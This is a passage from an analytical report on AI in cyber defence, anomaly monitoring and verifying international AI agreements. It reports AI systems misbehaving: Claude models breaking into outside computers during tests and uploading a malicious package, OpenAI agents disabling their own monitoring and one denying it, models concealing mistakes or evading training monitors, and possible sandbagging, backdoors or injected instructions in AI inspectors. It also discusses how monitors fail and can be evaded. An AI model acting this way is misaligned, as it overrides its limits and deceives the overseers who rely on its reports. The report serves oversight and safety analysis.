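The Glasswing figures don't cover this stage, because Anthropic counts an open-source flaw as patched once a fix has gone into the project's code. The 217 fixes in the ledger may not yet have reached many users. The delay is long for some of the equipment attackers exploit most. Ee and Kraprayoon cite the security firm Mandiant's finding that the four most commonly exploited flaws of 2024 were all in devices at the edge of a network, such as those that let staff connect from outside. Flaws in chip designs are rarer,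 but a flawed chip may stay in use for decades.

Some defences work before a patch arrives. An organisation can switch off features it doesn't use, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep records that reveal an intruder. AI can help with these defences too. At one bank taking part in Glasswing, Mythos helped staff stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal broke into a customer's email account.

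### How fast attack skill has risen

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has measured how far models can get through a complete attack. It built two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs a power plant. The Institute gave each model a goal and counted the steps it completed by itself.

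With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Raising the budget tenfold improved results by up to 59%, and an attacker needs only money to do that. These models made little progress on the industrial system, but Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had become the first to complete both attacks from start to finish.

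The cyber ranges are easier to attack than a well-run real network, because nobody is watching for intruders and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. The results therefore apply more to poorly defended organisations than to banks, but poorly defended organisations also take the longest to install patches.

AI models improved just as quickly at finding flaws, which both attackers and defenders can do. Anthropic reports that the best models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

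### When the attacker's advantage wins

The traditional argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw, while defenders have to worry about all of them. otto.barten and Martin (2025) call this the "many-to-one" problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*.

A simple calculation shows why it is so serious. Suppose a system has 100 usable flaws, and an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each of them, independently of the others. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

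1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 99%

If the defender fixes half of the flaws, the attacker's chance is still 92%. It falls to 40% once the defender has fixed 90 of them, and to 5% when only one is left. On these assumptions, most of the benefit comes from the last few repairs. A programme that finds every flaw but fixes only 4% of them hardly changes the attacker's chance.

But the calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. A defender who fixes everything a good model finds may then remove most of the flaws an attacker with that model could use, even if many others remain. Duplicate reports are some evidence of this overlap. Of the 97 scanner findings that testers checked, 11 repeated flaws that somebody had already found or that appeared elsewhere in the scanner's results.

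This overlap helps defenders only if they finish their repairs, because the flaws still waiting to be fixed are the ones an attacker is most likely to find. A company can also search for flaws before attackers can, by checking its private code before anyone outside sees it and scanning a new program before release. If it fixes what it finds, attackers may never get a chance to use those flaws. Anthropic expects software to become much safer in the long run for this reason, although it sees new risks in the period when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly.

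A properly fixed flaw also stays fixed, whereas an attacker has to keep finding new ones, so the supply of flaws should shrink over time. But it may not shrink, because programmers keep writing new code with new mistakes in it, and AI now helps them write much more. Better models also find flaws that earlier ones missed. Mozilla's staff had already searched Firefox with one capable model, and the next still found hundreds of flaws. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that an attacker with a better model would find nothing.

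Attackers who get inside a network usually have to take many steps to reach anything valuable, and a defender may need to notice only one. If each step carries a 20% chance of detection, an attacker who takes ten steps has about an 11% chance of going unnoticed. Unlike patching, detection protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. But somebody has to be watching and act before the attacker finishes, and a fast AI attacker could complete all ten steps before a person reads the first alarm.

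The law also restricts defenders more than attackers. otto.barten and Martin point out that an attacking AI can spread to any server it can break into, while a defender's AI generally has to stay within its own client's systems. A security company can't patch a stranger's insecure computer, even if criminals are using it to attack others. Defenders do have lawful access to money, staff and help from the authorities, but these are less useful during an attack that lasts an hour than over a period of months.

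Garrity sees little sign that Glasswing's discoveries matter to attackers. VulnCheck traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that have been used in real attacks. This is weak evidence either way. Anthropic reports flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before criminals hear of them, and the number would be low if this worked or if the flaws were never much use to anybody.

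AI seems likely to favour a defender like Mozilla, which controls its own code, has paid staff, and can send updates directly to most of its users. It favours attackers when the target is an old control system at a water plant, where the manufacturer may have stopped issuing patches and the operator can't easily switch the machine off to install one. Between these extremes, which side benefits depends on whether defenders get a strong model early enough and how quickly they act on what it finds.

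### Making a head start useful

In a 2025 report, Ee and Kraprayoon coined the term "differential access" for a strategy of shaping who can use AI's cyber capabilities so that defenders gain the greatest possible advantage over attackers. The strategy includes promoting access for defenders as well as keeping models away from criminals.

The 2025 report proposed giving models first to "keystone defenders", the organisations whose software many others depend on. Glasswing's launch partners fit this description well. But in June 2026 Ee and Kraprayoon warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had a concrete plan for the organisations that most need help. OpenAI was offering vetted defenders a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, through Trusted Access for Cyber, and its Daybreak programme also aims to get AI to defenders. The same criticism applies to Daybreak if hospitals and utilities can't use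 what they receive.

They compare the danger to China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus out for about two years. But China's vaccines were less effective than the best Western ones, and too few old people took them, so many died when the controls ended. Similarly, restricting a model for six months does little to protect a hospital that doesn't improve its cyber defences in that time.

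Triage here means choosing which defenders to help first. One approach is to start where a tool will reach the most people. For example, a company that already runs security for thousands of small businesses can add AI to its service without its customers having to learn anything new. The other approach is to start where an attack would do the most damage, such as in water, power and transport. Ee and Kraprayoon would also consider how long repairs would take. A power grid with good fail-safes may recover within hours, while a damaged water plant could need days.

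Those defenders then need tools that suit their work, a step Ee and Kraprayoon call translation. They suggest that American national laboratories build digital copies of the control systems that run physical infrastructure, so that developers can test AI tools without endangering the real systems. Operators would then report problems to the developers, who would improve the tools. The tools should do more than find flaws. A utility might get more from AI that writes patches, keeps a list of its equipment or sorts its alarms, because these jobs help defenders more than attackers. Governments could also promise to buy tools that pass specified tests, which would give companies a reason to build them.

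The last step, distribution, requires engineers to install the tools. Ee and Kraprayoon mention a proposal for a national service programme to train them.

Anthropic has since moved in this direction. In August it said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that it was building Claude Mythos 5, a later model, into security products that defenders already use, and offered $35 million in credits for work such as patching open-source software. In October it announced a programme that sends engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced the risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). The programme is too new to show whether a few engineers can make much difference to thousands of utilities.

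### Keeping the tools from attackers

The same skills help defenders and attackers, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so wider access carries a risk. A working exploit in a vulnerability report saves an engineer time during triage, but attackers can use it too if the report leaks.

The company now tries to separate the two uses with three levels of access. The lowest allows defensive work such as investigating a break-in. The middle one adds authorised attacks to test a system's security. The highest is for a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, where a mistake could kill people.

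Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of the restrictions in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, five times each. For ordinary users, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first request. At the defensive level, they blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. At the middle level, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, about the same success rate as without safeguards.

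The restrictions therefore seem to work fairly well against people with ordinary accounts. At the middle level, protection depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic has approved the right people and whether they keep their accounts secure. The test also does not measure how often the safeguards hinder honest defenders, which matters because a setting that blocks every attack is of little help if it also stops a hospital's staff from investigating one.

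### Relying on a few suppliers

A defender who uses one of these programmes comes to depend on the company that runs it and on the American government. When American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos in June, nobody outside the company could keep it running. The American government also helps review each new applicant for the highest level of access, so a European grid operator may need its goodwill to test its own network with the best tools.

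The supplier also becomes a tempting target. Anthropic holds details of thousands of unfixed flaws, and anyone who stole them would not need an AI model to find them. Security tools often have wide access to the networks they protect, so they can also give attackers a way in. Ee and Kraprayoon describe how attackers slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, a software package that many AI agent systems rely on, and used it to steal login details from people who installed the package.

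If most defenders search for flaws with the same model, they will tend to miss the same ones, and an attacker with a different model could use those against all of them. Scanning important code with models from several companies would reduce this risk, though maintainers would have even more reports to check.

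## Whether AI monitoring can catch dangers early

Patching always leaves some software flaws unfixed, so defenders also need to notice when somebody is exploiting one. Monitoring could also help detect a new virus spreading through a city, or an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) doing something its user never asked for. In each case, AI can search far more records than people could read, but almost all of them are harmless, which makes the rare dangerous case hard to pick out.

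### How anomaly detection works

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) distinguishes two ways to detect intruders on a computer network. In policy detection, the defender decides in advance what behaviour is unacceptable and looks for it. In anomaly detection, the defender treats anything unusual as suspect.

Anomaly detection software learns from past records what normal activity looks like. It then scores each new event by how far it departs from normal and passes the highest-scoring events to an investigator. On a company's network, the records might show when each employee logs in and how much data they read. If an accountant's account copies the entire customer database at three in the morning, that event gets a high score. A criminal may have stolen the password, or the accountant may be working late before an audit.

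This method can catch an attack that nobody thought to forbid. But unusual behaviour is often innocent, and what counts as normal changes whenever the company hires people or installs new software.

The defender also has to choose how high a score should raise an alarm. A lower threshold catches more intruders but also wrongly flags more accountants. The University of Texas' *Intrusion Detection* lecture points out that it is easy to build a detector that catches every attack, or one that never accuses anyone wrongly. A detector can do the first by flagging everything and the second by flagging nothing, but it is hard to do well at both.

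### Why most alarms are false

Suppose people start 10 million agent runs a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. On average, it catches 9.9 harmful runs a day. But 0.1% of the remaining 9,999,990 runs is about 10,000, so the share of alarms that are real is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. People tend to expect a much higher figure because they overlook how rare harmful runs are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

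Now suppose the detector wrongly flags only one harmless run in a million. It raises about 10 false alarms a day, and about half of all its alarms are real. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few harmful runs:

| Harmful runs caught | Harmless runs flagged | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
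| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 7 | about 10 | 41% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.9 | about 10 | 50% |

Axelsson did a similar calculation for a small computer network that produces a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. He doubted that any detector could do this well and still catch more than about half of the intrusions. Some tests in 1998 had seemed more encouraging, but the developers had already seen data very similar to what was used in the tests. AI detectors can be much better than those of 1999, but a company considering one should still ask whether its maker tested it on an unfamiliar network.

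Axelsson also thought that security staff would soon learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to check every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, but acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare.

The base-rate problem is much milder for common misbehaviour. If 2% of agent runs were harmful, about 95% of alarms from the first detector in the table would be correct. Monitoring is therefore better suited to measuring a model's common faults than to catching the one run in a million that could cause a disaster.

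### Letting AI investigate the alarms

If a person spent ten minutes on each of the 10,000 daily false alarms in the example, a company would need more than 200 full-time staff to find about ten harmful runs a day. An AI investigator could check the alarms first. If it dismissed 99.9% of the false ones and kept 95% of the real ones, staff would have about 20 cases a day to read, and nearly half of them would be real.

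The investigator can be more accurate than the detector because it examines far fewer cases. The detector has to check everything, which limits how much compute it can use on each case. For each alarm, the investigator has time to read the whole run, find out who owns the computer that the agent contacted, and check whether the user had permission. Once a detector catches most dangerous cases, a better investigator may therefore help more than a better detector. But it can't recover a case that the detector missed, and it adds little if the same evidence misleads both.

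Anthropic has tried this approach, using AI to search about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. In July 2026 it disclosed that the search had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly and left the connection open. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them, dating from January.

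Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed all 9.2 million and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work.

This is good evidence that AI can make such a search affordable, but weaker evidence that the search found everything, because Anthropic already knew about the four incidents and could tell Claude what to look for. The first stage would also have missed any harmful behaviour that left no sign of internet access. Using Claude to check Claude also risks a misaligned monitor protecting the system it is watching. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

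### When a warning buys time

An early warning is useful only if somebody can act on it:

time gained = how much earlier people detect the danger − how long they take to respond

Suppose an intruder needs ten days to steal a company's files, and the company would otherwise learn of the break-in only from the theft. A monitor that raises the alarm on the second day gives the company eight more days to respond. If the security staff need three days to confirm the alarm and shut the intruder out, they finish with five days to spare. If they need nine, the files will be gone before they finish. Staff could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second suspicious sign, but waiting would use up some of the eight days.

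Anthropic's four incidents took place in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a live monitor would have had several hours to stop each one. Detection of the January run came about seven months too late. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026) gives much shorter delays at OpenAI, which found one incident from May after ten days and another from July after 22 days. Even these delays are far too long to allow anyone to interrupt an agent that finishes its work within a day.

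According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had watched some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now uses a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. This cuts the response time almost to nothing, but each false alarm also ends a harmless task.

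OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the gentler response OpenAI chose for a model that works by itself for long periods. A monitor can pause the model and alert the user, who can let it continue if the alarm was false. This keeps false alarms from ending legitimate work, but the model stays paused until the user looks at the alert, and a user who doesn't understand what the model was doing may make the wrong decision.

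Finding an incident late can still buy time by giving a developer reason to slow down. The monitoring came too late to prevent the break-ins, but after the July disclosures, the evidence persuaded Anthropic to pause outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspend some of its riskier training for several weeks.

### Looking for new pathogens

Biological surveillance by sequencing means reading the genetic material in samples such as wastewater or swabs from travellers to see what is spreading. Software identifies known viruses by comparing the sequences with a database. An unknown virus isn't in the database, so the software has to look for something unusual, such as a previously unseen sequence that becomes more common every week.

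Sewage normally contains many kinds of harmless microbes, and their numbers change with the weather, the season and what people eat. If software followed 10 million sequences and wrongly flagged one in a million each week, a laboratory would have 10 false leads a week to investigate. AI could help by estimating what kind of organism an unfamiliar sequence comes from and whether it resembles anything dangerous. Biologists can also check an alarm by testing new samples from the same place or seeing whether the sequence is spreading in another city.

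In September 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a simpler kind of surveillance, inviting international travellers at a few American airports to give nasal swabs. Laboratories pooled the swabs, tested them for Covid-19 and sequenced the positive samples. By January 2022, the programme had reported the first known cases of the BA.2 variant in the United States and of BA.3 in North America.

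This shows that a modest programme can detect a new variant before ordinary testing does. It provides much less evidence that one could detect an unknown pathogen, because the laboratories knew which virus they were looking for and didn't need AI to recognise it. The warning didn't stop BA.2, which became the dominant variant in the country that spring.

In a podcast about her work on AI tools, Vaintrob recalls that schools kept their windows closed during the pandemic and that mask production did not increase as it should have. Faster sequencing wouldn't have fixed either problem. Her interviewer suggests that trusted AI advisers might have helped governments work out what to do. Vaintrob agrees that AI advice to policymakers could be a big improvement, though she worries more generally about whether people would adopt AI tools.

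An outbreak differs from a theft because the harm keeps growing, so early detection helps even if officials are slow to act, as long as their response eventually works. Suppose infections double every week, sequencing reveals the outbreak six weeks before hospitals would notice it, and officials need four weeks to respond. The formula above gives a gain of only two weeks, because officials act two weeks before hospitals would have noticed. But without sequencing they would have acted six weeks later, when there would have been 2^6 = 64 times as many infections.

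### Watching AI agents

A monitor can score each step an agent takes or read the whole run. OpenAI moved to reading whole runs after finding that steps could each look acceptable but together lead to something the user would never have approved. Scoring every step separately also makes the base-rate problem worse. If each of the 10 million runs contained 100 steps, a detector that wrongly flagged one step in a million would raise 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with 10 for a detector that wrongly flagged one run in a million.

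OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The improved safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. But it published no detection rate, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often.

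Anthropic checked whether its safeguards would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. Its new live monitors caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cyber safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents, and the safeguards that limit dangerous actions in some Anthropic products would have blocked two. But new monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the incident that most worried the company, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The live monitors' results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Anthropic built those monitors after learning about the incidents.

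OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, commits the company to tracking and disclosing misaligned behaviour. According to Mediafax, OpenAI stated in one of the six accompanying reports that it had detected models planning to conceal mistakes or other misbehaviour in 2.15% of the monitored working notes from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra's. The drop is encouraging if the monitor was equally good at detecting this behaviour in both models, but the true improvement would be smaller if Astra's concealment was harder to spot.

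Monitoring also lets developers detect misuse of their models that is already happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. A developer may see an attacker preparing before the victim's network records anything unusual. But a list of operations that Anthropic stopped can't show how many it missed, and the company can't see what criminals do with openly released models on their own computers.

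### False confidence

People may relax other precautions because a monitor is running, and the monitor may then fail. Anthropic switched off its biological weapons filters for eleven months on the systems that outside contractors used to rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the records that would have alerted reviewers.

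Anthropic later used Claude to check every message people had sent. Claude flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of them from the company's own teams or from safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the contractors, although Claude may have missed some conversations. The company's oversight is more of a concern, because in February, while the filters were still off, Anthropic published a report rating the risk from its models as "very low". It has since raised that rating to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that other such gaps exist.

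A lack of alarms is weak evidence that a detector works. In the example of 10 million runs, only one run in a million is harmful, so a run picked at random is 99.9999% likely to be harmless even if the detector is switched off. Operators need to test the detector, for instance by planting safe imitations of an attack and checking whether the detector flags them.

Monitoring can also fail after it raises an alarm, because people may not respond properly. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for training tasks that reward cheating, and people decide what to do about the tasks they flag. By the spring of 2026, problems were arising faster than people could deal with them, and reviewers sometimes dismissed real faults as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. Anthropic is now making it harder to dismiss an alarm.

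### Adversaries who learn what is flagged

Attackers can learn when the people monitoring a system are likely to ignore its alarms. Axelsson expected attackers to target intrusion detectors as more organisations used them. They can study a detector that is on sale, test what behaviour it misses, or attack the monitoring system itself.

Developers who penalise a model during training whenever a monitor catches it may unintentionally teach it to avoid the monitor instead of behaving well. Anthropic says it modified the monitor it uses in training to avoid encouraging this. The danger can also arise outside training. In October, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

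Keeping a monitor's details secret makes it harder to evade, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it works or treats people fairly. One compromise is to let independent auditors examine it in private. Developers can also run several different monitors and keep some out of training so that the model cannot learn from them.

### Surveillance and mistaken accusations

Governments and companies have always been able to collect more information than they could read, which has limited surveillance. An AI investigator removes much of that limit. The system that examines 9 million transcripts for signs of a break-in could also examine 9 million private messages for signs of disloyalty, at a cost many governments could afford. Anthropic reported disrupting seven kinds of malicious use in 2026, including surveillance.

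Anomaly detection is particularly easy to abuse because nobody has to say in advance what is forbidden. A journalist who contacts a new source or a citizen who joins their first protest is also behaving unusually.

Governments can also find new uses for emergency systems. Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its Covid-19 app, TraceTogether, only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. After public criticism, it passed a law limiting police use of the data to serious crimes. A monitoring programme introduced because of AI could expand in the same way, and the emergency that justifies it may have no obvious end. Laws can restrict what officials may do with the data, set a date for deleting it, and require the programme to expire unless legislators renew it.

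Vaintrob hopes AI could reduce the conflict between safety and privacy, so that preventing the release of dangerous viruses wouldn't require watching everything people do. One possibility is to adapt the AI arms inspector that she and Cotton-Barratt proposed for treaties to examine private information, report only whether it found a particular danger, and then provably forget the rest. The people being monitored would have to trust that the system forgets and that nobody can secretly use it to search for something else. Until engineers can demonstrate both, collecting less data is the safer way to protect privacy.

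False alarms become much more serious when the response is to accuse somebody. With the first detector in the example, a company that closed every flagged account could cut off about 10,000 innocent customers a day to stop ten harmful runs. Even with the detector whose alarms are right half the time, it would wrongly punish about as many people as it caught. An alarm that justifies pausing an agent for ten minutes may not justify closing an account, and a report to the police needs even stronger evidence. If one government mistakenly accused another of making a biological weapon, the accusation could start the kind of crisis that monitoring is supposed to prevent.

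Investigators can also establish what happened but misjudge why. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to believe it was attacking a simulation. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It also said it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account of its beliefs. Anthropic had complete transcripts and could rerun the model to test its explanations, whereas an investigator who suspects a person or a foreign laboratory will usually have much less evidence.

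## Whether AI can help verify international agreements

A government that suspects a foreign laboratory of breaking an agreement can get better evidence if both countries have already agreed to let each other count chips, examine records and question staff. MIRI's proposed halt and the AI Futures Project's slowdown both depend on this kind of verification. Most known methods need hardware and inspectors more than clever software. AI could make some of these methods cheaper, and might eventually inspect secrets that no government would show to a foreign official.

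### What an agreement would need checked

To verify an agreement that limits the training of powerful AI, each country needs to know where the others' AI chips are, what their large data centres are doing with them, and whether they have hidden sites. If the agreement also limits what finished models can do, each country needs to know that tests of those models are genuine.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI. They assumed that a cheating government would be willing to spend billions of dollars to avoid detection. They still thought that countries could probably verify many agreements, even if the need came very soon, provided that political leaders were strongly committed and allowed inspectors in. Most of the more technical methods would take years to develop.

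*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, reaches a similar conclusion. It also makes pessimistic assumptions, and finds that governments could verify limits on AI in data centres within a few years if they worked seriously towards it. Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices, particularly weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

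### Finding the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips more than the buildings that house them. Each country would declare its AI data centres and enter every chip's owner and location in a registry. Inspectors would visit and check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. Between visits, cameras and controls around the site would make it hard to remove chips. Governments could also gather the chips into fewer buildings to make monitoring easier, while companies continued to own and use them.

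Countries could start tracking AI chips at once. The hardest part is tracing the millions already sold, because Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. Those factories depend on a few specialised machines, so inspectors who tracked the machines could probably prevent secret chip production for years. Very capable AI could make this less effective if it helped a country find another way to make chips.

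Chips could also prove their location remotely. Servers at known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster, so a chip that replies within a millisecond can be at most 150 kilometres away. The chip signs each reply with a secret digital key. If a government extracts that key, it can move the chip anywhere and leave another computer in its place to answer the messages.

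Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips protect their keys well enough against the most capable states, and expected secure replacements to take at least two years. A faster option is to put existing chips in a case with a separate secure processor, so that any attempt to tamper with the processor destroys the chip. They estimated that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install widely.

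### Checking what the data centres run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check how they are used. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator logs every job and how many chip-hours it took. Inspectors try to confirm enough of the log to show that the chip-hours they can't confirm are too few for a forbidden training run.

One way to confirm the log is to run samples of the declared work again and see whether the results match. Suppose the log divides the month's work into pieces of equal size and 1% of them are false. If inspectors re-run 300 pieces chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one false piece is:

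1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

An operator could falsify fewer pieces, but a large training run uses too many chip-hours to fit into just one or two.

The inspectors need the original code and data to do this, so both countries must trust the data centre where they re-run the code. Scher and Thiergart say such a data centre would be hard to set up. Harack and colleagues' main scheme also needs one, along with simple verification devices in the data centres under inspection.

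Inspectors could also allow groups of, for example, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another but limit each group's connection to the outside. Each group could still answer users' questions, because a chatbot's answers contain relatively little data. But it could not efficiently join thousands of other chips in a training run, where chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model. This method requires no access to anybody's code. Scher and Thiergart found it especially promising because it needs only minor changes to existing equipment, although inspectors would have to keep watching the cables.

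A government trying to cheat could disguise one kind of work as another, which limits what inspectors can learn from a data centre's power use. Inspectors also can't safely ignore medium-sized sites, because a country might divide a forbidden training run among several data centres with 5,000 chips each.

When inspectors test a finished model, the developer could show them a harmless one and use another in private. To detect this, a secure area of a chip can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's weights, and inspectors can check that the model they test has the same fingerprint as the model in daily use. The test itself may still be unreliable, because a developer can make its model perform badly on purpose, or the model may do so by itself. Scher and Thiergart warn that it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

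### Hidden sites

A hidden AI data centre gives off no radiation, and from a distance its chips look much like other computers. Scher and Thiergart thought intelligence agencies might find sites with more than 50,000 AI chips but would often miss smaller ones. They would search for secret buildings mainly as a backup to tracking chips from the factory.

People may be the best source of evidence about undeclared work. Countries can protect whistleblowers, offer them asylum and let international inspectors interview AI researchers in neutral places. These methods need no new technology and can reveal things a device can't measure, such as a secret plan to start training next year. Scher and colleagues would also rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their treaty's ban on dangerous research, which may leave little physical trace. Whistleblowing is much riskier in a country that watches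 its researchers closely.

### What AI could add

AI could help most where inspectors have too much material to read. It could compare satellite images with customs records and electricity use, and flag a warehouse that imported cooling equipment and draws as much power as a small town but has no registered chips. It could also check a data centre's logs against its power readings and look for jobs that don't match the readings. Inspectors would still need to choose some samples at random, or an operator might learn what kind of entry the AI won't flag.

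Re-running old work mostly takes computers, but engineers also have to set up unfamiliar code and decide whether a small difference in the results matters. AI could do much of the engineers' work. It could also review code for forbidden training methods, though a ban on methods is harder to check than a limit on chip-hours.

None of this replaces access to the sites themselves. A satellite can show that a building exists, but only inspectors or trusted devices can count the chips inside it. Intelligence agencies looking for a few hidden sites would also find that most of the AI's leads were innocent, because of the problem of rare events described in the previous section.

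Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. The organisation that monitors for secret nuclear explosions runs a worldwide network of sensors, which also constantly pick up earthquakes. Researchers built a machine-learning system called NET-VISA to work out which signals came from the same event. When they tested it on the network's data, it missed far fewer events than the existing software and found some that human analysts had overlooked.

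This is good evidence that AI can help experts interpret data from a trusted network. It is much weaker evidence that AI can help verify agreements on AI, because the suspected government would often supply the logs that an AI inspector reads, whereas a nuclear explosion shakes the ground regardless of what the government wants.

### An inspector that keeps secrets

A human inspector who reads a rival's training code to look for violations also learns how the rival trains its models, and can't forget it afterwards. An AI inspector could read the code inside a sealed data centre and report only whether the rival had kept the rules, after which both sides could erase the AI.

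Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries jointly build an "evaluations bot" for testing each other's models. A thorough test involves repeated experiments, some extra training and direct access to the model's weights, and no country would want to give a rival's staff that access. The bot would have it but would send out only the result the countries had agreed to share.

This is an example of structured transparency, which means arranging an exchange of information so that people learn what they need for an agreed purpose and nothing more. If an AI inspected a Chinese data centre on behalf of the United States, the arrangement would need five properties:

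- Americans can't see the files that the AI reads.
- China can't give the AI false or incomplete files.
- The AI's answer reveals nothing beyond what the two countries agreed to share.
- Americans can confirm that the answer came from the agreed AI, running without interference.
- Neither country can change the procedure by itself.

Cryptography and secure chips can help with most of these, but they can't show that a file is true. An operator could submit an invented log, replay old camera footage or leave out the records of a secret project. An AI that reasons perfectly from forged records will reach the wrong conclusion. Forgers will have AI too, so inspectors can't rely on documents looking convincing. The best defence is to compare sources that the operator would find hard to forge together, checking that the logs agree with the chips' own signed records, the electricity supply and what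 staff say in interviews.

Even yes-or-no answers can leak secrets if the inspecting country can keep asking questions. It could identify a model's size from 1,024 possibilities with ten questions, each asking whether the model is larger than a given size. The two countries would therefore have to agree before the inspection on the questions and how often the AI answers them.

The AI may be the hardest part to trust. One country could secretly train it to approve any data centre whose records contain a certain phrase, and the other country could test it thousands of times without using that phrase. To prevent this, both countries could watch the whole training process, inspect the training data and each repeat parts of the run to check that they get the same model. Even if the AI was trained properly, the country under inspection could still manipulate it by hiding instructions in the files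 it reads. Scher and Thiergart say that models would have to resist such manipulation much better before they could verify agreements.

Each country could bring its own AI inspector into the sealed data centre instead of sharing one. If the two AI systems disagreed, human inspectors could examine the disputed records. This arrangement would make it harder for one side to corrupt the result. But the host would be letting a rival's AI see everything, so it would have to be very sure that only the agreed answer could get out.

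In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart guessed that AI inspectors of this kind might take one to four years to develop, and rated their feasibility as medium. AI has improved a great deal since then and can now review huge numbers of records, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows. But Anthropic was checking its own records and had no reason to trick the AI. Both countries would also have to be sure that the inspector had no aims of its own, which gets harder as AI becomes more capable.

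### Catching a violation in time

Breakout time is how long a party that breaks an agreement needs to gain a decisive result from doing so. An agreement is stable only if other countries can find the violation and stop it sooner than that:

detection time + response time < breakout time

The response time includes confirming the evidence, deciding what to do and doing it.

Suppose a secret project needs eight months to build a decisive AI system and other countries need three months to stop it. They then have five months to find it. If they have a 20% chance of detecting it each month, the chance that they find it within five months is:

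1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%

If the project needed 15 months instead, they would have 12 months to find it, and the chance would rise to 93%. Better monitoring can do as much as a longer breakout time:

| Chance of detection each month | Caught within 5 months | Caught within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 72% |
| 20% | 67% | 93% |
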